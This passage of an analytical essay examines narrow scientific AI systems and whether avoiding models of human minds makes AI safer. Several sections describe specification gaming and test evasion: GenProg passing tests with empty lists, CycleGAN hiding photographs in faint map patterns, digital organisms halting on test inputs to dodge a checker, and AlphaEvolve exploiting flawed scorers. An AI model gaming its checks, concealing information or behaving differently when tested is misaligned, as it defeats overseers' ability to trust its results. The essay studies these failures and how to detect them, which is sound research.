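They also did not measure the bulk modulus directly. They pressed a small tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus *E*, which describes stiffness along one direction, and converted it using

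*K* = *E* / (3(1 − 2*ν*))

where *K* is the bulk modulus and *ν*, the Poisson ratio, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They took *ν* = 0.30 from DFT. If the real value were 0.25, the estimate would be a fifth lower. The experiment still shows that MatterGen can produce a design that leads to a stiff material, though it tests the exact target only roughly.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) disputes that the compound was new. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered oxide with the same crystal structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. That oxide was in the database MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and the training data included several ordered versions of it. The known oxide also has a higher bulk modulus, 181 GPa.

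Zeni and colleagues had already reported that their sample was disordered, but they thought it had one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. Juelsholt reanalysed their X-ray data and found a ratio of about 43 to 57, which is closer to the known compound. He attributes the difference to a setting in the original analysis that treated the atoms as motionless. He also warns that his figure could be wrong, because the published data do not describe the instrument well enough.

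Nobody seems to have reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆. However, tantalum and chromium can mix in any proportion within this structure as long as tantalum makes up no more than about 65% of the metal atoms, so endless compositions remain unreported. Juelsholt argues that a new composition matters only if it opens an unexplored area or has better properties, and this one does neither. His criticism is convincing for this compound, but it does not show that all of MatterGen's designs are copies. The model also generated more than 2,000 experimentally known structures that were not in its training data.

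### From predictions to materials in use

MIT has "no confidence in the veracity of the research" behind a paper that linked AI-assisted materials discovery to new products, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed that researchers using an AI tool at a large American company discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, The Decoder reported. MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, concluded after an internal review that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). The paper's figures are therefore not evidence that AI speeds up materials research, nor that it doesn't.

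Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a more modest picture. Researchers measured a property of MatterGen's oxide, but Zeni and colleagues say MatterGen's designs would need further study before anyone could judge them suitable for a particular use. The corrected A-Lab results concern whether the laboratory made its targets, and Szymanski and colleagues leave device performance to future work. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, contrasts millions of predicted stable structures with only several hundred that experimenters had made. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) blame scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight.

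### Did these systems need a model of minds?

GNoME learned to predict a crystal's energy from its elements and the distances between its atoms, and MatterGen learned to restore crystals that its developers had scrambled. Neither system had any information about what people believe, and training did not reward either for persuading anyone.

People can give such a system their goals as numbers. In one test, Zeni and colleagues wanted magnets that would not depend on risky supply chains, so they gave MatterGen one target for magnetic density and another for an index of supply risk. Cobalt and gadolinium, which often cause supply problems, almost disappeared from its designs. The network only had to learn which crystals scored well, because people had already worked out what makes a supply chain risky.

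The A-Lab is a less clear case because its recipe programs learned from procedures in 24,304 publications. They partly reproduce which powders chemists tend to mix, so in a very limited sense they predict human behaviour. But the procedures are about ingredients and temperatures, and the programs would propose the same recipe regardless of how a chemist might react to it. The human influence on their training data is much closer to that in AlphaFold's protein archive than to that in the training data of a general model, such as those behind newer agents that run laboratories by calling narrow tools.

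Cheetham and Seshadri recommend building more solid-state chemistry into the systems, such as the fact that rare-earth elements behave very much alike, and comparing predictions more carefully with known structures. A better understanding of people would not have fixed the main errors. People did judge what was worth making, for example when they chose the A-Lab's targets and the four MatterGen candidates that went to the laboratory.

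## Can a system with no model of minds still mislead its users?

A chemist who trusted GNoME's list without checking it would probably count some known compounds as new, although GNoME learned nothing about chemists. A system can mislead people in at least three ways. In confident error, the system lacks relevant information or has learned a pattern that does not hold in the case at hand, and it gives a false output with no sign of doubt. In specification gaming, it exploits a loophole in its objective. In strategic deception, it creates a false belief to serve its goal.

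Only strategic deception requires a representation of what somebody believes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes a simple case of specification gaming. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by random changes and selection, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

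A single false output is often not enough to show which of the three processes produced it. It can help to compare the system's score with a measurement that played no part in its training. Suppose a scorer approves 30 of 100 designs from an early version of a system, and a laboratory confirms 25 of them. After more training against the scorer, the scorer approves 95 of 100 and the laboratory confirms 50. The designs have improved, but the gap has grown from 5 to 45, which suggests that the system has learned to produce some feature that raises the score without helping designs pass the laboratory test. If the gap had stayed the same, the scorer might just be imprecise.

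Researchers can distinguish gaming from deception by changing the check while keeping the task the same. A trained system that games one check will usually fail a different one. A system that represents its overseers could adjust as soon as it detected the change, without further training. But failing the new check does not rule out deception, because a deceptive system may not detect the change. Researchers can also look inside the system for a representation of the observer or, as in the bluffing game, test whether the output changes when the observer's reaction is fixed in advance.

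### Invented structure in proteins

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact shape for an intrinsically disordered region, a part of a protein that has no stable shape. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), this is a plain misrepresentation, because by convention biologists read the output as a picture of the molecule's three-dimensional structure.

The diffusion module produces sharp detail even where the network is uncertain, which explains the invented structure without involving readers. The invention is an error rather than a case of gaming, because training did not reward it. Experiments usually cannot determine the positions of atoms in a disordered region, so the training score had little to compare the output with there.

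The developers' remedy was to train on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which show disordered regions as loose strands. This relies on disordered regions tending to stay extended and exposed to their surroundings, while invented structure is usually compact. A biologist who knows the convention can read a loose strand as a sign of disorder, though it isn't the region's true shape, since a disordered region has no single shape.

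Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared predictions for 72 proteins with DisProt, a database of protein disorder. The predictions disagreed with the database for 32% of residues, and they classed 22% of residues as hallucinations. The study is a small preprint, and its 22% includes ordered regions predicted to be disordered, so it does not show how often AlphaFold 3 predicts structure where there is none. They argue that AlphaFold's confidence score is not enough to catch these errors. This matters because, by their figure, disordered proteins make up 30% to 40% of all human proteins.

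### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a system that translates between two kinds of image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without telling it which belonged together. One network, *F*, turned photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, and *F* and *G* had to produce images that passed as real. Training also penalized the difference

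‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖

between a photograph *x* and the version that came back after *F* had turned it into a map and *G* had turned it back. A similar term applied to maps.

This was supposed to make the map show what was in the photograph. But a map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of individual trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and nobody could recover the original from what the map visibly shows. Yet *G* reproduced it almost perfectly. In one example, *G* restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

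When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas of the map that had looked empty. Such a pattern can hold a lot of information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. If a program raised some of them by one step out of 256, nobody would see the difference, but the choice of which values to raise could store about 25 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph. CycleGAN's encoding is more complicated than this and spreads the information about a single tree far beyond the tree's place in the image.

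Chu and colleagues then damaged the maps to find out what *G* was using. Fine-grained noise of only about three brightness steps harmed the reconstruction nearly as much as any stronger noise, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, did little harm. *G* therefore seems to have relied mostly on the hidden pattern and much less on the visible map.

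The training did not take into account how any person would see the map, although the result looks like concealment. The pattern had to be faint because the network judging the map would have classified it as fake if the pattern were visible, and it had to be readable so that the photograph could be reconstructed. *F* does contain information about how *G* will respond, which comes close to the part of the definition of a model of minds that covers what other agents will do. But *G* is a mathematical function with no beliefs, and *F* contains no such information about the people who use the map.

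This is specification gaming, and the remedy Chu and colleagues propose is consistent with that. They suggest giving the map an extra channel that could hold the information openly, so that training would no longer push the networks to hide it. This would not help if the system's goal were to mislead the people looking at the map.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

The case that looks most like scheming comes from digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes and compete to survive. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, worked with digital organisms that ran faster, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed certain computing tasks. He wanted to study how they became robust to harmful mutations, without interference from mutations that sped up copying.

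Ofria set up the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that every test had used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

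No organism had to know that it was in a test. Most mutants with a useful speed-up would have copied themselves quickly everywhere, including in the test, so the system would have deleted them. A mutant that also happened to halt on the test inputs would have survived, and its descendants would have spread. The effect on the experiment was still the same as if the organisms had situational awareness, because passing the test was no evidence of how an organism would behave outside it, as with the coding assistant that can tell tests from real use.

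Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability *p*, the chance that it skips the task in the test but performs it on a given later occasion is *p*(1 − *p*). This chance peaks at 25% when *p* = ½, and is zero if the organism always performs the task, because the test would detect it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

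So gaming can persist after a new check is introduced if selection continues. An organism that halted on the old inputs had no way to respond to random ones. The population adapted because new mutants kept appearing and the system kept deleting those that failed. Such selection cannot prepare a population for a check it has not yet faced, and the population adapts only after many of its members fail. A deceiver that models its overseers could anticipate the check and pass it the first time.

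Another experiment in the collection is harder to classify. Robots earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, and they could signal with a blue light. After some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up at the poison. Selection rewarded these robots for misleading others, so the false signal was more than a side effect. But an evolved robot would presumably keep lighting up at the poison even if all the others ignored it, and only later generations would stop. By the test from the bluffing game, then, the robot does not signal in order to deceive.

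These accounts show what selection can do but not how often it does so, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### AlphaEvolve and its scorers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies selection to current research problems. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a scorer, a fixed program that runs each candidate program and gives it a number.
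2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The scorer runs the new programs, and the better ones go back to the model.

In the mode used most, each program searches for a mathematical object instead of producing one directly. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search that covers millions of objects with little computation. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces the method to an earlier system, FunSearch, which produced one of the first results by a language model on an open problem.

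Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known results for 23 of them, matched those results for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Some of the results it matched were already known to be the best possible. One improvement concerned how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Another was a set of 112 points on a 64 by 64 grid, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had guessed that such a set existed but had failed to find one in many months of trying.

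Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have got any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring. On the first problem they tried, the scorer approximated an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with highly irregular ones for which the approximation failed, giving impossibly high scores.

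A second case concerns networks of points connected by lines. If lines connect half of all pairs of points, the network need not contain any triangles, because the points can form two equal groups with lines only between the groups. If lines connect two thirds of the pairs, at least 2/9 of all sets of three points must form triangles. Mathematicians have proved the minimum share of triangles for every share of connected pairs.

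Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve without being told what the problem was. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The scorer plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of connected pairs, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

The area came out smaller than the proven minimum allows because the scorer wrongly treated every point on its straight lines as if a real network could reach it. The true curve bulges above the straight line between some of its points. Halfway between the two examples above, the line is at 0.111 but the proven minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had chosen its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. When Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with a valid bound, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

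A surprising score can also be a discovery. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of which inequalities hold for a family of polynomials. The results suggested that slightly stronger inequalities might hold. When they inspected the polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

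### What the language model adds

AlphaEvolve shows how strongly a scorer can push a system towards loopholes, but it is not evidence that such a system lacks a model of minds. Its programs are written by a general model trained on a great deal of text by and about people, and the model uses what it learned there. For one classical inequality, it proposed the function known to be best within two rounds. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the quantity and recalling the theorem. When they told it that a better construction existed for another problem, it immediately began to find better ones.

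A model like this may well represent what the author of a scorer is likely to overlook. Georgiev and colleagues did not test whether AlphaEvolve used such a representation to find loopholes. Ofria's organisms found loopholes through random mutation, so AlphaEvolve did not need the representation to find its own. A useful experiment would be to replace the language model with random edits, or with a network trained from scratch on code without comments, and compare how quickly loopholes appear. If they appeared much faster with the general model, its broader training would be helping, though what helped might be knowledge of numerical methods rather than of people.

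The risk also depends on how programs are scored. A model of what sounds convincing can't help a program score well if the scorer is a fixed calculation, but it could help if the scorer relies on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Georgiev and colleagues list such answers among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

### Checks outside the loop

Georgiev and colleagues could tell that the area under the lines was wrong because mathematicians had already proved the minimum. Open problems have no known answer to compare with, so they also needed checks that had not been used in the selection. For some problems, they had a fast scorer that used approximate arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

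The researchers went further with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a setting with finitely many points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of AlphaEvolve's sets, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes in several cases. For one of the three-dimensional sets, AlphaProof translated Deep Think's proof into Lean so that the kernel could check it. The proofs in four dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* treats such checking as a general requirement for mathematical discovery by AI: either a computer must be able to confirm a proof, or an expert must certify the result.

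A second check is most useful if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first. If two independent checks each pass 10% of bad candidates, only 1% will pass both, but up to 10% may pass both if the checks rely on the same faulty approximation. GNoME's more accurate energy calculation assumed a temperature of absolute zero, as the original did, so it could not reveal the problem with disorder that chemists later found.

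People with experience of a subject can also notice what a scorer leaves out. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program for working out the layers of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its solutions scored very well on a standard measure in geophysics, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

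If developers keep retraining a system until it passes an outside check, the check gradually loses its independence and becomes part of the selection process, as Ofria's revised test did. Kumar and Garrabrant had the same concern about developers who revise a system until they can no longer see its flaws. Laboratory experiments are harder to overuse in this way because they are slow and expensive, and directly measuring the property people want leaves fewer loopholes.

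Developers can keep a check reliable by never using it in training. This works well against a system that has only learned to exploit its scorer, because such a system has no way to anticipate a check it wasn't trained on. It would be less reliable against a general model that has been trained on descriptions of how laboratories verify their results and can predict what they will check next.

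## What research can narrow systems not do?

The narrow systems that have done well all worked on questions that people had fixed before training began. Each had an easy way to score its attempts, and either a large supply of clean examples or a simulator good enough to produce them.

| System | Question | Source of examples | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | What shape does this sequence fold into? | Measured structures | Comparison with a measured structure |
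| AlphaGeometry | Which extra points make this proof possible? | Random diagrams and a symbolic engine | The symbolic engine |
| AlphaProof | Which steps prove this statement? | Mathlib and translated problems | Lean's kernel |
| GNoME | Is this crystal stable? | Computed energies | A more expensive calculation of the energy |

The time each check takes matters because these systems learn or search by making many attempts. If a check takes a hundredth of a second, a computer can score a million attempts in under three hours. If a check takes a week and the laboratory can run 100 experiments at once, a million attempts take about 190 years.

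AlphaFold's developers could score a prediction instantly because other people had already measured the protein structures, a process that takes months or years per structure.

### What the Protein Data Bank cost

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. By April 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold 2's training data, it held about 140,000. Its American operators estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so repeating the laboratory work behind those 140,000 would cost roughly $14 billion. At the same price, replacing the 245,396 entries that Sun and colleagues analysed would cost about $25 billion.

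This money went towards structures that biologists wanted for their own research. DeepMind could train a neural network on them because journals had come to require authors to deposit their results in a public archive. It also helped that biologists agreed to describe a structure as a list of atoms and coordinates, which means the same thing in every laboratory. In much of biology, even a very large budget wouldn't buy data this clean. How a cell responds to a drug depends on the type of cell, how it was grown and when the response was measured, so two careful laboratories can get different results without either being wrong.

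A simulator can replace an archive of measurements. AlphaGeometry needed no measurements because its symbolic engine follows the rules of geometry exactly. GNoME's simulator is less exact, as its trouble with disorder showed. No simulator of a whole human body is close to good enough, so medicine is a good place to see the limits of the approach.

### From a protein's shape to a medicine

Consider a company that wants to develop a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. A structure predictor helps with some of its work and is nearly useless for the rest:

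| Step | What the company has to find out | Does a structure predictor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | Who needs a treatment, and whether one seems possible | No |
| Choose a target | Which protein to block to slow the scarring | A little, by showing whether a drug could bind to it |
| Find a molecule | What binds to the protein, where and how tightly | Yes, a great deal |
| Improve the molecule | Whether it dissolves, lasts long enough in the body and leaves other proteins alone | Partly, mainly for the other proteins |
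| Test it in cells and animals | Whether it is toxic, and at what dose | Very little |
| Phase 1 trial | What dose people can tolerate | No |
| Phase 2 trial | Whether it seems to help patients | No |
| Phase 3 trial | Whether it helps enough to justify its side effects | No |
| Approval | Whether a regulator accepts the evidence | No |

Even a perfect prediction of how a molecule blocks a protein does not show that the protein is the right target. Blocking it may not slow the disease, and the developer may not find out until patients have taken the drug for months.

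A made-up example shows how this affects the value of better predictions. Of 100 drug programmes, half find a molecule fit for human trials, and a tenth of those molecules become approved drugs, which makes five. If structure prediction became so good that every programme found a suitable molecule, and nothing else changed, approved drugs would double to ten and failures in trials would double to 90. If the programmes instead chose better targets, so that 30% of the molecules succeeded in trials, the original 50 molecules would yield 15 drugs.

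Isomorphic Labs is the most direct attempt to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spun it out of DeepMind in 2021, and the two companies developed AlphaFold 3 together. Isomorphic announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November 2026, bringing its total to more than $7.7 billion. According to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026), the company had not yet moved any drug candidate into clinical trials at the time.

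Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, had said that its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he changed this to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported. According to a profile in The Pharma Letter, several candidates are in the last laboratory and animal studies before a company asks American regulators for permission to test a drug in people. The November announcement by Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions positive preclinical results "setting the stage for clinical entry" but gives no date.

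Five years without a trial is not unusual for a company that starts with no drugs, so the delay is weak evidence about whether the predictions are good. Isomorphic Labs claims that its newer system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the bound molecules least like those in the training data. AlphaFold 3's own tests gave the least information about these cases. The company also claims that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a molecule binds better than physics-based methods do, without needing a measured structure. The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated these results. Even if they are correct, a drug candidate can still fail because it is toxic or because the body absorbs it badly or breaks it down in the wrong way.

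Isomorphic Labs' contracts reflect this uncertainty. Eli Lilly and Novartis paid it $82.5 million upfront in 2024 and promised up to $2.9 billion more if their programmes reach certain milestones. The upfront payments were less than 3% of the possible total. Drug companies often structure deals this way, and these two did so despite good predictions of binding.

Other companies have taken drugs designed with the help of AI much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to help choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib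 had succeeded in phase 3 trials by the end of 2025. Chemists found it by combining physics simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as "AI-designed" is debatable.

Isomorphic Labs' platform may also not be narrow in the way AlphaFold is. In its November announcement, the company says the platform combines its predictive models with "proprietary agents that navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". It doesn't explain what these agents learned from. If they run on general models, the company's eventual drugs will not be evidence of what narrow systems can do by themselves.

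### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Medicine lacks both the data that narrow systems need and an easy way to check their results. Even in planetary motion, which has both, a narrow system can miss what a physicist would most want to know.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

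*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. His law also covers tides, falling apples and the path of a rocket, about which Kepler's ellipses are no help.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has made the same step. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position. It had 109 million parameters and learned only from orbits. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

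Then they gave it a different task. They showed it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system and trained it further to predict the rest. A network that had been using Newton's law internally should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One of them was

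*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all, so moving a planet twice as far from its sun would leave the force unchanged. Two of the other formulas have the same defect. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. They found something similar in the board game Othello, where networks that nearly always proposed legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly. The incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as the training task required.

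Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the network had failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other, so it had to learn the layout of space from the data, and only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors.

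This gave them a good predictor, but it still relied on Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. When the network could see 100 past positions, its internals encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It encoded the force almost perfectly only when they restricted it to the last two positions, which raised the R² for the force to about 0.999 and lowered the R² for the ellipse to about 0.9.

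This is probably because a network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse through them, so it has to work out the force. For example, if a planet's coordinate was 10.0 a moment ago and is 10.4 now, it would be 10.8 next if no force acted on it. If it is 10.7 instead, the missing 0.1 is due to gravity. With 100 positions, the network can fit the curve and continue it without working out the force.

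The reply shows that the failure was avoidable, but it does not make automated discovery look much easier. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also had to know about forces and ellipses to look for them inside the network. The network with the longer memory made better predictions because noise affects a fitted curve less, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the network that contained the law of gravity.

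The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the network's internals, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses the law on a new task. A network can contain information it doesn't use. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the mechanism would do better on truly unfamiliar cases. They also used simpler simulations, with one time interval instead of two and the same gravitational pull from the sun in every orbit.

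Narrow systems can sometimes find laws if people build enough physics into them. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data after its designers had built in his laws of motion. But this approach requires someone to know what kind of law to expect. For many purposes, it hardly matters whether a system has learned the underlying laws. A biologist who needs a protein structure can use AlphaFold whether or not it has learned any physics. It does matter when the useful result is a new concept, or when the next case is unlike anything in the data.

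### Where the data are

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who use it may drift towards such topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this drift in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. The model identified 310,957 (0.75%), and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

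Using AI seems to help individual scientists' careers. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues still found a large advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which suggests that the gap isn't only due to ambitious scientists at rich universities being more likely to adopt AI.

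To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that places each paper at a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area each batch of papers covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less than the typical batch of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that built on AI research also engaged with one another 22% less.

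The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in papers that use AI with the range in other papers from the same period. It doesn't measure how much AI has narrowed science as a whole, though people often describe it that way and the paper's own abstract says that AI "shrinks" the range of topics. If AI users write extra papers on popular topics while everyone else carries on as before, the AI papers will be more concentrated but no topic will disappear. Science as a whole narrows only if people leave the other topics, which is plausible, for example because funding and students may follow the citations.

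Most of the AI in this study is also unlike AlphaFold. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that are decades old. Like AlphaFold, they need data, and Hao and colleagues conclude that AI research moves towards the areas with the most data.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI papers are concentrated on a few popular topics. In most fields, the five most popular topics account for a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that rely on other research methods show no such concentration compared with papers that report no method, so it is less likely that any technical method would have had the same effect.

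AlphaFold itself seems to have drawn biologists the other way, towards unfamiliar proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper, offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that people already know. When AI can fill only small gaps, it makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of that work. They turn to more novel questions only when AI can fill large gaps. On this account, AlphaFold may have crossed that threshold, at least for proteins, while most of the tools that Hao and colleagues counted have not. This is a theory about incentives, and nobody has measured where the threshold lies.

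### Research about people

A ban on modelling minds rules out some research subjects, however specialised the system is and however much data it has. For example, a psychologist who studies why patients stop taking their medicine wants to know what they believe about it. Some think they are cured, and others have read that the pills are dangerous. A developer could train a narrow system on thousands of interviews to predict who will stop, and it might work well. But it would have a model of minds, because its task is to predict what people believe and will do.

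Narrow systems can do only some medical research. A program that measures a tumour on a scan needs to represent only tissue. Depression and pain are different, because doctors assess them largely from what patients say about themselves. To design good drug trials, a system must also allow for patients' expectations. Patients often feel better because they expect a treatment to work, which is why trials give some of them a placebo.

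Much of social science can make some progress without modelling people's beliefs. An epidemic model can treat people as particles that meet at a certain rate, and it may predict the first weeks of an outbreak well. But when people hear about deaths and stay at home, the rate changes. A modeller can measure the new rate afterwards, but to predict it she has to consider what people will fear and whom they will trust.

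Forecasts about people can also change what they describe. If a respected institute predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. By contrast, a protein folds the same way whatever anyone publishes about it. An economic forecasting system that ignored how readers would react to its forecasts would miss one of the causes of the event, but one that took their reactions into account would be choosing its outputs partly by their effect on people's beliefs, which is part of strategic deception.

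### Can alignment research do without models of people?

Of the topics STEM AI would not be allowed to work on, AI alignment would matter most to the people who proposed it. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, which STEM AI avoids in order to be safe. Hubinger compared 11 proposals and thinks STEM AI is the only one that could not help with aligning later systems. The others might at least produce an assistant for the next round of research.

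A STEM AI could make the world more dangerous even if it never did anything wrong. Suppose it designed a computer chip that made large models ten times cheaper to train. Every developer, including the careless ones, could then afford a far more capable model, but none would know any more about how to control it. Hubinger calls the result a vulnerable world situation, after Nick Bostrom's idea that some technologies would make catastrophe likely by default. The same worry applies in a milder form to today's narrow systems, because better materials and algorithms also make AI cheaper.

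Hubinger also suggests that cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else an advanced AI might produce, so a developer who mainly wants those would lose little by giving up the rest. Such advances could also give one group enough of a lead over everyone else that it had time to align other kinds of AI properly, if it used the lead that way. Hoping for this is uncomfortable, because the group would have enormous power over everyone else.

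Garrabrant was more hopeful. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, he suggested that people may be able to build a very capable AI that only solves physics problems, that this may be safer, and that it may be enough to save the world. He gave the last claim a small but not negligible probability. With made-up figures, if the first claim has a 60% chance of being true, the second a 50% chance given the first, and the third a 20% chance given both, the whole plan has a 6% chance. Garrabrant thought the combination was likely enough to deserve a lot of attention, given that hardly anyone was working on it.

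Shah disagreed somewhat with all three. He accepted that AI can do some science without learning from people, giving AlphaFold as an example, but he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human input. The narrow systems built since then have not settled this, because they are more cases like AlphaFold, in which people chose the question and the system answered it. None of them can decide which questions in a field are worth asking, which is a large part of what Garrabrant's plan would need.

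Hubinger mentions that a STEM AI might get around the problem by working on whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The emulated person could then do the alignment research, perhaps much faster than anyone with a biological brain. The AI would have to understand microscopes, neurons and computers, but not what the person thinks. Hubinger says it is quite unclear whether this would work or help.

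The suggestion moves the model of minds from the AI to the emulation, which would contain a complete human mind. Somebody would have to decide whose brain to copy, what rights the copy had and whether its judgement could be trusted after a thousand years of subjective time. The plan also has the weakness that Hubinger identified in the sandbox, since the AI would be building something that thinks about people. And the knowledge needed to emulate a brain might let developers build brain-like AI first, which would bring back the danger the plan was supposed to avoid.

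Alignment research may be better treated as several tasks, some of which meet the conditions for a narrow system quite well. A theorem prover can check that a program confining an AI agent has no bugs of a certain kind. Training a sparse autoencoder, the tool researchers used to look inside protein models, is a well-defined optimisation problem. But when the network under study is a general model, someone has to work out what its features mean, and a feature for flattery is hard to recognise without knowing what flattery is. Testing whether a chatbot manipulates its users is harder still without some idea of how users react.

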